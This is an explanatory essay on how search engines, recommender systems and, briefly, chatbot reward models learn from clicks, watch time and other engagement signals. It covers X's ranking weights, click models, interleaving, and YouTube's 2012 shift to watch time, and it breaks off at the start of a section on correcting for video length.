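# Click and engagement optimization in search and recommender systems, and its lessons for chatbots

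## How search engines and recommenders learn from user behavior

A search engine takes a query and returns a ranked list of documents. A recommender system picks films, posts, products or songs for a person without a query, using records of what that person did before. Both draw on collections too big for anyone to look through, so the order of results determines most of what people see. Since about 2002, the companies behind these systems have increasingly set that order by training models on their users' behavior: what people click, how long they stay, what they share and what they hide.

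Researchers divide evidence of users' preferences into explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgment that a user gives on purpose, such as a star rating, a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Implicit feedback is behavior that a company records as a sign of preference without asking the user, such as clicking a link, buying a product or watching forty minutes of a film. Some actions are hard to classify, such as liking a cousin's holiday photo, which is deliberate but may have more to do with the cousin than with the photo. Engagement is the industry's term for any measured activity on a platform, from clicks to return visits.

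### One request, from start to finish

A slow, accurate model can't score billions of items in the fraction of a second before a page loads, so most large systems work in stages. In the usual arrangement, described in *E2E-GRec* (2025), candidate generation cuts the billions down to a small set with methods that need little compute, ranking scores that set with a more elaborate model, and re-ranking adjusts the result for concerns such as diversity and revenue. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) already called the split between retrieval and ranking "classic" when it described YouTube's system.

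The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because the company publishes the code. The notes to its May release describe how the feed selects posts (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the server loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts through two components, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns the ones from followed accounts, while Phoenix searches everyone else's posts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers (an embedding), a second does the same for each post, and Phoenix retrieves the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. This produces a few thousand candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

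Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, estimates how likely this particular viewer is to take each of a list of actions on each post. The May notes list 15, among them liking, replying, reposting, lingering, tapping "not interested" and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

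X released its working weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press article, went through them. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. On the negative side, "not interested" had −43.2 and a report −234. Here is how those weights would treat two posts, with probabilities invented for the purpose:

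| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 5% | 0.025 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
| Report | −234 | 0.002% | −0.005 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Score | | | 0.050 | | 0.107 |

Post B scores twice as high because the viewer is much more likely to reply to it. Under these weights, that outweighs the viewer being less likely to like it and five times as likely to report it.

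Each weight multiplies a prediction about one viewer, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. After the August release, many people misread the weights, dividing 234 by 0.5 and announcing that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers clarified this the next day, according to Antipov. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the sum without a very large weight.

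*A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that the system then lowers some scores. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%. The system picks the top 50 posts, checks them for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35.

The model learns the probabilities from data, and later user behavior will expose its errors. The weights are constants in a configuration file. Data can't show that a reply deserves ten times the weight of a like, because that is a decision about what the feed is for. Newer designs still use fixed weights. For example, *Gryphon-v2* (2026) presents a recommender that replaces the separate retrieval and ranking stages with one model but still combines the scores for different tasks using fixed weights.

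Platforms change these weights often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the commentator Mick's reading of the code that X released in early December 2026, reports that the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72, while the weight on a like had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Although the penalty grew in absolute terms, it fell from about 86 likes to about 79. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to tell what a given change did.

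### How behavior becomes training data

Once the items are on the screen, the system logs what the user does, and the log is used to train the next version of the model. *DRanker* (Khokher, Nemirovsky et al., 2026) describes this process for the Disney+ homepage, where a daily job turns several months of viewing into hundreds of millions of training examples. The model predicts whether a profile will start a title and how long the viewing will last. The researchers keep only each profile's first viewing of a title, since they regard the homepage as a place for discovering things and a tenth viewing of the same film reveals little about discovery.

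The model also needs examples of titles people did not want, which no log records directly. One option is to use titles that the homepage showed and the viewer ignored. Matching viewing logs against display logs took too many resources at first, so the team drew random titles from the catalog and treated them as unwanted. This worked well, although viewers had never had a chance to refuse most of those titles.

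A label can also depend on when the user acts. *A Multi-Source Ensemble Approach to Candidate Generation* (2026), about a vacation rental site, labels each displayed property by what the user does with it within a set window, such as seven days. With that window, a cottage that a user sees on Monday and books on Friday counts as a success, but one booked two weeks later does not.

Logs are also shaped by the system that produced them. Early versions of the Disney+ model scored well on past data, but Khokher and colleagues found that they recommended a small set of popular titles to nearly every profile, regardless of what it had watched. Popular titles collect more viewings, so a model that learns from viewings recommends them more. The team's remedy assumes that a viewer who starts an obscure title probably wants it, while a viewer who starts a hit may be following the crowd. This assumption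 seems reasonable, but nobody checked it by asking viewers.

### Why companies turned to logs

The older way to build a search engine was to pay experts to judge whether documents were relevant to a query, then tune the system to agree with them. *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (Joachims, 2002) argued for using clicks instead, because expert judgments are slow and expensive to collect and ordinary users rarely agree to give explicit feedback. A large search engine already received millions of queries a day. For each one, it could record the query, the ranking shown and the links the user clicked, using a server that logged each click before sending the user to the page. This data cost almost nothing to collect and was more current than expert judgments, which matters when the best results for a query change from week to week.

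Logs also record the choices of the person who needed the information. In an example from Joachims, a user searched for "support vector machine", a machine learning method, and clicked the results at ranks 1, 3 and 7. Two of the three were software, a program and a demonstration, and the links the user skipped included an introduction to the subject. A paid judge who saw only the query would very likely have marked the introduction relevant, and in general it was, but this user seems to have wanted something to run.

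Users click more on results near the top of the list, even when those results are no better than the ones below. Because of this position bias, which was clear from the start, a click partly reflects the ranking the user was shown. Companies therefore kept paying relevance raters, who judge results by written guidelines, while also using click logs.

### Measuring whether a ranking is good

The simplest measure is the click-through rate, the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. An item that gets 30 clicks in 1,000 showings has a click-through rate of 3%. The rate measures how one item did in the places where it appeared, not the quality of a whole list.

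For that, many researchers use discounted cumulative gain, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, defined in 2002. Raters grade each document, say from 0 (useless) to 3 (highly relevant). The measure adds up the grades down the list, but divides each by the logarithm of its rank, since users are less likely to get as far as the lower results. Take a list whose top three documents have grades 3, 2 and 3. With logarithms to base 2, the first grade counts in full and the others follow:

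3 + 2/log₂2 + 3/log₂3 = 3 + 2 + 1.89 = 6.89

If the collection holds at least three documents of grade 3, the best possible list has grades 3, 3, 3 and a total of 7.89. Dividing the actual total by 7.89 gives a normalized score of 0.87, which can be compared across queries.

The original definition does not discount the second position, because the logarithm of 2 to base 2 is 1. Swapping the first two documents therefore leaves the score unchanged, and the orders 3, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 3 both get 6.89. The version now in common use divides by log₂(rank + 1), which gives 5.76 for the order 3, 2, 3 and 5.39 for 2, 3, 3.

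Discounted cumulative gain needs grades, and it can run on old data without live users. To find out how a change affects real users, companies run an A/B test. They split users at random into two groups, give one the old system and the other the new one, and compare an average, such as clicks per person or the share who come back the next day. Because the split is random, with enough people the groups should differ only in the system they got, so any gap in the average beyond ordinary noise is the effect of the change. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes a related method in X's published code. A fixed formula assigns every pairing of post and viewer to one of 100 buckets, and engineers can withhold the posts in some of those buckets to see what difference they make.

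These tests have to be large because the gains in a mature product are small. Khokher and colleagues credit their ranker with a 0.5% rise in daily active users. If 40% of subscribers open the app on a given day, a 0.5% rise takes that to 40.2%. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × p(1 − p)/d² users, where p is the starting rate and d is the difference to detect. Here that is 16 × 0.24/0.002², or 960,000 users per group. Small services have too few users to detect effects of this size, and even large ones detect them most easily in behavior that happens often and soon.

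### What the measures stand in for

Companies such as Disney+ and X use proxy metrics, such as daily active users and copied links. A proxy metric is a measurable quantity that a company optimizes in place of a goal that is hard to measure, such as giving the viewer a good evening. An A/B test can establish that a new ranker raised the proxy, but it may not show whether people are better off.

The proxy often tracks the goal, since people mostly click on things that interest them, but not always. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* reported in August 2026 that a Stanford-led study found X's feed misinterprets outrage. One remedy is to give users more ways to object. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the ranking formula Twitter published in 2023, supports the heavy weight on "not interested" because it gives users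 a way to object, but argues that clearer and more explicit controls would be far better.

Chatbots also learn from human reactions. A chatbot begins as a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The developers then show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a single number, r. They fit it so that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means a probability of about 88%. Finally, the chatbot produces replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Although the comparisons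 are explicit feedback, the reward model works much like the predicted likes and replies in a feed, in that it estimates how people will react and the system then maximizes the estimate. Unlike a ranker, which can only choose among things that others have made, the chatbot writes the replies that are scored.

In both cases the question is what happens when developers optimize a system for a measure of users' behavior instead of for what the users want. Logs don't record what people want, so researchers have had to study the question indirectly, by comparing clicks with the time people spent afterwards, or time spent with what the same people said in a survey.

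## Clicks as evidence of relevance, 2002 to 2009

Before researchers could train a search engine on clicks, they had to work out what a click means. Joachims argued in 2002 that a click should not be treated as a vote for the page. He used records from LASER, a search engine for the websites of Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. LASER had run three ranking methods, and people who judged the results found them substantially different in quality. If clicks were votes, users of the better methods should have clicked higher up the list, because those methods put good results nearer the top. But the average rank of the clicked results was almost the same for all three methods (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users probably look through the first ten or so links and click the most promising ones, however good or bad the results are overall.

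### Preferences from skipped links

If users pick the best of the links they see, a click is still evidence about the links they skipped. In the "support vector machine" search, the user clicked links 1, 3 and 7. Someone who reads from the top must have seen link 2 and skipped it before clicking link 3, so link 3 probably suited them better. By the same reasoning, link 7 probably suited them better than links 2, 4, 5 and 6. The clicks give these five comparisons, but no evidence about links 8 to 10, which the user may never have reached, or about whether link 1 was better than link 3.

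Most learning methods of the time needed a label for each document, such as "relevant", and could not use pairs. Joachims therefore adapted the support vector machine, a method for separating two classes of examples by as wide a margin as possible. Each document gets a score, w · Φ(q, d). Φ(q, d) is a list of numbers describing how document d relates to query q, such as how many words they share, and w is a list of weights, one per number. Each pair then becomes an inequality:

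w · Φ(q, d₃) > w · Φ(q, d₂)

Finding the weights that satisfy as many inequalities as possible is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves it quickly for large problems. The ranking SVM, as the adapted method is known, solves an easier problem in which a pair can fail at a price:

minimize ½ w · w + C Σ ξ

subject to w · (Φ(q, dᵢ) − Φ(q, dⱼ)) ≥ 1 − ξ and ξ ≥ 0, for every pair in which the user preferred dᵢ to dⱼ

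Each pair has its own ξ, which is zero if the preferred document scores at least one point higher than the other and otherwise equals the shortfall. The constant C sets how much shortfalls matter compared with keeping the weights small. Small weights help the model do well on new queries.

Suppose there are two features, how well the title matches the query and whether the page is in Google's top ten. Link 3 has the values (0.9, 0) and link 2 has (0.4, 1), so the difference is (0.5, −1). With weights of 1 and 1, link 3 scores 0.5 lower than link 2, and ξ for the pair is 1.5. With weights of 3 and 0.5, link 3 scores 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point higher, and ξ is 0. Since the formula uses only differences between documents, an ordinary support vector machine can find the weights by treating each difference as one example.

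To test this, Joachims built Striver, a search engine that sent each query to Google, MSNSearch, Excite, AltaVista and Hotbot and reordered their combined results. About 20 researchers and students in an artificial intelligence group at the University of Dortmund used it as their search engine from late October 2001. After three weeks they had produced 260 queries with at least one click. Joachims trained the ranking SVM on those queries, and the group continued searching with the new ranking.

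The learned weights made sense for these users. The match between the query and the result's title counted most, followed by a place in Google's top ten. The weights also favored pages from CiteSeer, a site for scientific papers, and penalized pages with long URLs.

### Interleaving two rankings

To find out whether the new ranking beat Google's, Joachims needed a comparison that would not fail the way LASER's averages had. He used interleaving, which merges two rankings, A and B, into one list. At any point in the list, the numbers of top results the user has seen from A and from B differ by at most one. All results have the same format, so users can't tell which ranking a link came from. If a user clicks links 1, 3 and 7, for example, they must have passed the top four results of both rankings to reach link 7. If three of the clicked links are in A's top four and one is in B's (a link can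 be in both), A wins that query.

For each of 88 queries, users saw one list that merged the learned ranking's results with Google's. They clicked more of the learned ranking's results on 29 queries and more of Google's on 13, a statistically significant difference. Another 27 queries were ties, and 19 had no clicks. The learned ranking also beat MSNSearch by 18 queries to 4. Joachims concluded only that the learned ranking was better than Google for this group, which is the right scope because the users were colleagues with similar interests, while Google had to serve everyone.

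Interleaving works better than comparing click totals for two reasons. First, totals are ambiguous. A user who clicks nothing may have found the answer on the results page or may have found nothing worth opening. Interleaving merges the two rankings into one list, so users choose between them directly. Second, some people click much more than others. In an A/B test, a few heavy clickers in one group can hide a small difference between rankers, while in an interleaved test every user sees results from both.

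In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested which measures of searchers' behavior could detect the better of two rankings, using the search engine of arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers. They degraded one ranking so that they knew in advance which was better. None of eight measures based on totals, including the number of clicks, how often users rephrased their queries and how often they left without clicking, detected the difference reliably with the traffic available. Interleaving, which mixes results from both rankings into one list and compares the clicks each ranking's results receive, gave accurate and consistent answers. Greg Linden called the result surprising in his blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008) and repeated the researchers' main explanation, that searchers find it easier to state a preference between two rankings.

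The first way of merging lists has a flaw. Suppose A ranks three results *a*, *b*, *c* and B ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Depending on a coin toss, the merged list is *a*, *b*, *c* or *b*, *a*, *c*. A click counts for whichever of A and B ranks the result higher, so a click on *a* counts for A, and a click on *b* or *c* counts for B. If a user clicks one link at random, B therefore wins two times out of three, although random clicks contain no information about quality.

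Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims proposed team-draft interleaving, which works like two captains picking players. In each round, a coin toss decides whether A or B goes first. The system then adds each ranking's highest result not yet on the list, and credits each click to the ranking that supplied the result. Both rankings supply the same number of results, in equally good positions on average, so random clicking produces a tie. *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search* keeps the older merging method and corrects its bias afterwards. Across ten experiments on Amazon's live search, it reports a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests and high correlations between interleaving and A/B results.

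Interleaving has since become a routine tool. *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) described it as increasingly popular and combined the evidence on it, including data from two major commercial search engines. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports 75 large experiments on Amazon's product search. The method shows which of two rankings attracts more clicks, but not whether people come back the next month, since every user gets the same mixture of the two.

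### Where people look

Preference pairs inferred from skipped links depend on a guess about what users read. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, checked the guess by recording eye movements. They asked 34 Cornell undergraduates to use Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic, and got usable eye-tracking data from 29. Five judges also ranked the results on each page by how promising they looked, without seeing Google's order.

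The students mostly read from top to bottom. Before clicking the third link, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and the first 74%. They rarely looked far below the link they clicked, though they saw the next one about half the time. The first two results got almost equal attention, but the first got far more clicks.

That gap may exist because Google's first result was usually better than its second, or because the students preferred whatever came first. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second experiment with 22 students, 16 of whom gave usable eye-tracking data. A server between the students and Google changed the order of the results for some students. Six of the 16 saw Google's normal ranking, five saw it with the top two results swapped, and five saw it in reverse order. None of the students suspected a change.

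The swapped condition gives the clearest evidence on the top two links. This table counts the searches in which a student clicked exactly one of them:

| Ranking | Link the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The better link won more often when it came first. In that position, it won 19 times out of 20 in the normal condition and 15 out of 16 in the swapped one. When it came second, it won 2 out of 7 and 7 out of 17. Joachims and colleagues called this trust bias, on the theory that students relied on Google to put the best result first. The counts are small, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. A fuller account, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and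 colleagues, 2007), gives a p-value of 0.003 for each condition. It is also more careful about the cause, treating the effect of position as established and trust in Google as a conjecture. That seems right, since the experiment measured clicks and not beliefs.

The reversed condition showed that the quality of the results also affects clicks. Students who got Google's results upside down looked further down the page, and the average rank of the links they clicked was 4.03, compared with 2.66 for the normal ranking. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per query instead of 0.80. Even so, by the judges' ordering, they clicked worse results than students with the normal ranking did. A click therefore depends on how good the other links on the page are, as Joachims had inferred from LASER. The researchers described clicks as "informative but biased".

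Comparing a clicked link with the ones skipped above it avoids much of this bias, because the user has passed over higher-ranked links to reach it. The resulting pairs agreed with the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% for agreement between judges. Other rules had misleadingly high scores. One, which prefers a clicked link to the unclicked link just below it, agreed with the judges 84.1% of the time. But such pairs mostly repeat Google's own order, and Joachims and colleagues calculated that a user who always clicked the first link, whatever it was, would score 62.4% on the same rule.

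When a user skips a result and clicks one below it, the resulting training pair ranks the lower result above the higher one. A model trained only on such pairs tends to learn the current ranking in reverse, as Chapelle and Zhang (2009) pointed out in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*. In 2002 Joachims had already added 50 artificial pairs for each clicked link, ranking it above randomly chosen candidates, partly to keep the new ranking close to the original ones. *Investigating the effectiveness of clickthrough data for document reordering* tested methods that reorder results according to click preferences and found no consistent improvement, and sometimes poorer results, so pairs can be a poor basis for reordering a page even when four out of five are right.

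### Modeling position

Researchers also tried to estimate how much of a result's click-through rate comes from its place on the page, and to remove that part. Models that do this are called click models. The simplest, the position-based model, splits a click into two steps. The user has to look at the result, and then has to find it relevant:

P(click) = P(examined at rank) × P(relevant)

The first factor, the examination probability, depends only on the rank, and the second depends only on the document and the query. Suppose all users look at rank 1 and a quarter of them look at rank 4. Document A is at rank 1 and is relevant to 30% of the people who look at it, so it gets 100 × 1.0 × 0.3 = 30 clicks per 100 showings. Document B is at rank 4 and is relevant to 60%, so it gets 100 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 15. A search engine that sorted by click-through rate would keep A on top, although B would get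 60 clicks at rank 1. Dividing B's 15 clicks by 0.25 recovers the 60, and the later method of inverse propensity weighting builds on this division.

The calculation needs the examination probabilities, which a click log doesn't contain. A method called clicks over expected clicks uses the average click-through rate at each rank instead. But search engines put better results higher, so the average at rank 1 is high partly because the results there are good. Suppose the typical result is relevant to 50% of users at rank 1 and to 20% at rank 4. The averages are then 50% and 5%, a tenfold drop, although attention fell only fourfold. Item A scores 30/50 = 0.6 and item B scores 15/5 = 3, so B looks five times as good as A when it is only twice as good. To get the right answer, a company needs to see the same result at different ranks, which it usually can because search engines change their rankings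 all the time.

The position-based model is hard to reconcile with the eye-tracking study, where students looked at the first two links about equally often but clicked the first much more. An examination probability estimated from clicks will include some of that preference for the first link, so it measures the advantage of a rank more than how often users look at it.

A second weakness is that the model ignores what else is on the page. The cascade model puts the other results back in. A user reads from the top, clicks the first result that seems relevant, and leaves. The chance of a click at rank i is then the chance that the user wants result i and wanted none of the results above it:

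P(click at i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Item B has a relevance of 0.6. At rank 2 under item A, which 30% of users want, it gets 42 clicks per 100 showings (0.7 × 0.6). At the same rank under a result that 90% of users want, it gets 6 (0.1 × 0.6). The position-based model predicts the same number of clicks in both cases.

*An experimental comparison of click position-bias models* (Craswell, Taylor and colleagues, 2008) tested such explanations by altering the live ranking of a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. Moving a result up the page doesn't change its quality, so any change in its clicks must come from its new position or its new neighbors. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks. The data did not fit the idea that some users click rank 1 whatever is there, or the idea that attention simply fades down the page.

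Chapelle and Zhang, who worked at Yahoo, found a case that shows how much a result's clicks can depend on the results around it. When people in Britain searched for "myspace", the search engine normally put uk.myspace.com first and www.myspace.com second. The www address got clicks in 11% of searches when it was second, and in 97% when variations in the ranking put it first. A model that adjusts only for position, trained on the searches where the www address was lower down, predicted 21% for first place, because results on average get about twice as many clicks at rank 1 as at rank 2. The cascade model's explanation is that nearly nine in ten users left with the first link, so few remained to click the second, however good it was.

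The cascade model is also too strict in allowing exactly one click per search. When Chapelle and Zhang evaluated it on logs from Britain, they had to throw out searches with several clicks or none.

### Attractive results and satisfying ones

All these models treat a click as a sign that the result was relevant, but users click before they have read the page. They are judging a title and a few lines of text. Chapelle and Zhang therefore gave each result two numbers. Its attractiveness, a, is the probability that a user who looks at the link clicks it. Its satisfaction, s, is the probability that a user who has clicked finds what they wanted. The relevance of the page is the product:

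r = a × s

The rest of the dynamic Bayesian model describes how a user moves down the list. A user who clicks a result and is satisfied stops there. Any other user looks at the next result with probability γ and otherwise gives up. A γ of 0.9 fitted the logs best, so users were fairly persistent.

If γ is 1, so that only satisfied users stop, the two numbers come from simple counting. The user must have looked at everything down to their last click, and that click must have satisfied them. Attractiveness is then the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of searches in which it was at or above the last click. Satisfaction is the share of its clicks that were the last one. Take two invented pages for the same query:

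| | Page X | Page Y |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which users looked at the link | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 600 | 400 |
| Clicks that were the user's last | 180 | 320 |
| Attractiveness | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Relevance | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Page X does better than page Y on clicks, but 420 of the 600 people who opened X went back and tried something else. Y does much better on satisfaction. Rankers that learn only from clicks would still favor X, and so would an interleaved test.

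In practice, satisfaction was hard to estimate. Chapelle and Zhang used their model to rank pages for 392 queries and compared the order with the grades of paid relevance raters, using normalized discounted cumulative gain over the top five results. The cascade model scored 2.4% lower than theirs, and a model that adjusts only for position scored 5.8% lower. Leaving out satisfaction lowered the score by only 0.5%, which could have been chance. One reason is that a user's last click does not always indicate satisfaction, since some users click a link, find it useless and go to the next page of results. When Chapelle and Zhang added links outside the ten results to the model, such as advertisements at the top and the "next" button at the bottom, the difference from including satisfaction rose to 1.2%, which was statistically significant.

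A ranking function that Chapelle and Zhang trained only on relevance estimates from clicks scored 4% below one trained on about a million preferences taken from raters' grades. Clicks are therefore a workable replacement for raters in countries where a company has few or none. Training on both gave a 2% gain over the raters' preferences alone, which is a large improvement by the standards of web search.

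For one in five pairs of pages, though, clicks and raters disagreed about which page was better. Sometimes the users seem to have been right. For the query "adobe", raters preferred the company's home page, but most users clicked the link for Acrobat Reader, presumably because they wanted the program. For "travel insurance", users favored well-known insurance brands over small travel insurance specialists that raters considered more relevant. It is less clear who was right in that case, since a familiar name may be a good reason to trust an insurer or just an easy choice. In other cases, clicks reflected misleading text on the results page rather than the relevance of the page it described.

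A model based only on clicks also can't distinguish a user who read the answer on the results page from one who gave up. Chapelle and Zhang suggested that future versions of their model allow for satisfaction without a click. They also expected the time a user spends on a page to be very helpful in predicting whether the page satisfied them.

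## YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time, 2011 to 2016

YouTube, Google's video site, soon began to use time spent as its main sign that users were satisfied. In early 2011, engineer Cristos Goodrow took charge of its search and recommendations. The team mainly wanted more video views, so it trained the recommendation system to maximize clicks, and views surged. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the engineers then noticed that people often switched quickly between videos instead of finishing long ones.

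Goodrow's example was a search for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video whose thumbnail showed a knockout punch. The user would click and find a man in his living room talking about the punch, then go back and try another video. Each attempt added a view, so a user who needed four attempts to find the fight generated four times as many views as one who found it immediately.

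### The reply girls

Some producers made a living from this weakness. YouTube let users post a video as a response to someone else's and displayed responses prominently beside the original. From around mid-2011, roughly a dozen young women and some automated accounts posted responses to popular videos. The women, known as "reply girls", wore low-cut tops that filled the thumbnails, and they often had little to say about the original video. In *YouTube seeks to shut down reply girls* (Daily Dot, March 2012), Eördögh explained that the women also chose tags that led YouTube's system to list their videos as related to popular ones.

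Most viewers left within seconds, but their clicks still counted as views, and views brought in advertising money. Sources estimated that the women earned between a few thousand dollars and $10,000 a month, according to Eördögh's *YouTube's traffic still affected by the Reply Girls*, published two weeks after YouTube changed its system. Dislikes may also have helped the videos, because YouTube reportedly counted them as activity, like comments, and ranked the videos higher. In February 2012, complaints from other YouTube users attracted press coverage, and the company labeled the videos as spam.

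### The changes of 2012

In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), YouTube announced on March 12 that time watched would replace clicks as the leading signal for choosing suggested videos. The company compared its old system to suggesting a TV show because many people had briefly flipped to it while channel surfing. When the change took effect in mid-March, views fell by about 20% in a single day.

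Goodrow told WNYC Studios that the change was not just a reaction to the reply girls and that the team had been working on it since the previous year. He compared clicks to a shop's sales figures for a camera, and watch time to customers telling the shop how much they liked the camera after buying it. The comparison makes watch time sound better than it is, because it measures only how long people watch, without asking them whether they like the video.

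The change hurt the reply girls. Alejandra Gaitan, the best known of them, told Eördögh that her videos now stayed in the related list for one to five hours instead of a day or two. Her views had dropped from hundreds of thousands to around a thousand. The change also affected producers who didn't make reply videos. Kaleb Nation reported losing at least 15% of his traffic, while Joe Penna gained 15%. Another producer, whose videos Goodrow considered misleading, phoned YouTube to say he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage.

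In August, YouTube explained the change in a post titled *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. The company argued that viewers who watch more are happier with what they have found, that producers get more engaged audiences, and that more viewing creates more chances to earn revenue. It also wanted to compete with television. People watched over four billion hours of YouTube a month, but the average household watched several hours of TV a day. YouTube said the new system looked beyond the next video to the ones the viewer would watch after it, so the aim was a longer visit.

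YouTube cited more time watched and longer average views as evidence that the change was working. Since the system was now selecting videos for time watched, these figures couldn't show that viewers were happier. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that the average view had grown from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 minutes, but that total time on the site was down. If the number of views had stayed 20% lower, a 17% longer average view would have meant about 7% less viewing overall. For YouTube's claim of an immediate increase to be true, either the number of views must have partly recovered or the average view must have lengthened by more than Softpedia reported.

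In October 2012, YouTube also began using watch time to rank search results. Hits and likes had previously been the main factors in search ranking, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012). YouTube said its experiments with the new ranking led to "less clicking, more watching".

### How to rank videos by expected watch time

To rank by watch time, a system has to predict it for each video it might show. Covington, Adams and their colleague Emre Sargin described YouTube's method in 2016. It adapted logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of an event such as a click. The model is trained on past showings of videos to give high probabilities to those that were clicked and low ones to the rest. Normally every showing has the same weight in training. YouTube instead gave each clicked showing a weight equal to the time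 the user spent watching, and each unclicked one a weight of 1.

Here are two invented videos, each shown 100 times:

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 10 | 4 |
| Minutes watched per click | 0.5 | 6 |
| Total minutes watched | 5 | 24 |
| Odds of a click, equal weights | 10/90 = 0.11 | 4/96 = 0.04 |
| Odds, weighted by minutes | 5/90 = 0.06 | 24/96 = 0.25 |
| Actual minutes per showing | 0.05 | 0.24 |

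Video A wins on clicks, and video B wins easily once minutes are the weights. The weighted odds also come close to the actual minutes per showing. To see why, consider what training does with video B. It looks for the p that makes this sum as large as possible:

24 × log p + 96 × log(1 − p)

The best value is p = 24/(24 + 96) = 0.2, and the odds are p/(1 − p) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. In general, for N showings with k clicks:

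odds = total minutes / (N − k) = (total minutes / N) × 1/(1 − k/N)

The first factor on the right is the expected watch time per showing. The second is an error that depends on the click-through rate, k/N, and inflates the estimate by 11% for video A and 4% for video B. Because users click on only a small share of the videos they are offered, the error is usually small enough to ignore.

YouTube's model was a neural network that used many features of the user and the video, so it could make estimates for videos with little history. Its last step computed the odds directly, and the ranker sorted videos by a simple function of the result. When the researchers went back to equal weights, the model's error rose by 4.1%. But their error measure gave more weight to long views, so the weighted model was likely to do better on it. The method became widespread, and *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation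 System* (2025) still described this kind of weighting as common.

### The advantage of long videos

People can spend more time on a longer video, regardless of how much they like it. If viewers watch 40% of a 20-second video and 40% of a 60-second one, they spend 8 seconds on the first and 24 on the second. A model that ranks videos by predicted watch time will put the longer one higher, even though viewers may have found the two equally interesting.

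Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, found this effect in more than 20 billion views on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and found that the app increasingly recommended longer videos over 11 months. As with popular titles at Disney+, this shift can reinforce itself, because a system that shows more long videos collects more data about them. Weighting by watch time makes this worse by giving long views more influence on the model. *DVR* (2022) reports that models trained to predict watch time overestimated it for long videos, underestimated it for short ones, and recommended almost no short videos.

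Whether this is an error depends on the goal. Someone with ten minutes may watch one long video or twenty short ones, and the platform gets ten minutes of watch time either way. In 2012 YouTube said it wanted longer visits, but its 2016 model estimated the watch time from showing a video once. Ranking by that estimate favors the long video even when it doesn't lengthen the visit.

Producers adapted almost immediately. In its August 2012 post, YouTube said that some were making videos longer to collect more watch time, while others were making them shorter so that viewers would finish a larger share. It told both groups that changing the length wouldn't necessarily help. Animators had a particular complaint, because a minute of animation takes far more work than a minute of talking to a camera. According to Cartoon Brew, an animator named O'Donovan complained that YouTube was now rewarding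 minutes watched and frequent uploads, and that independent animators could supply neither.

Over the following years, many videos became much longer. Jenna Marbles, for example, was posting two-and-a-half-minute sketches around 2012 and later made videos of more than 16 minutes, according to an article excerpted by VideoNuze. The article attributed the change to the recommendation system, citing a Pew Research Center study that followed YouTube's suggestions through more than 170,000 "random walks". But Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes producers who also wanted room for an advertisement in the middle of a video, so ranking can't explain all of the growth in length.

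### Correcting for length

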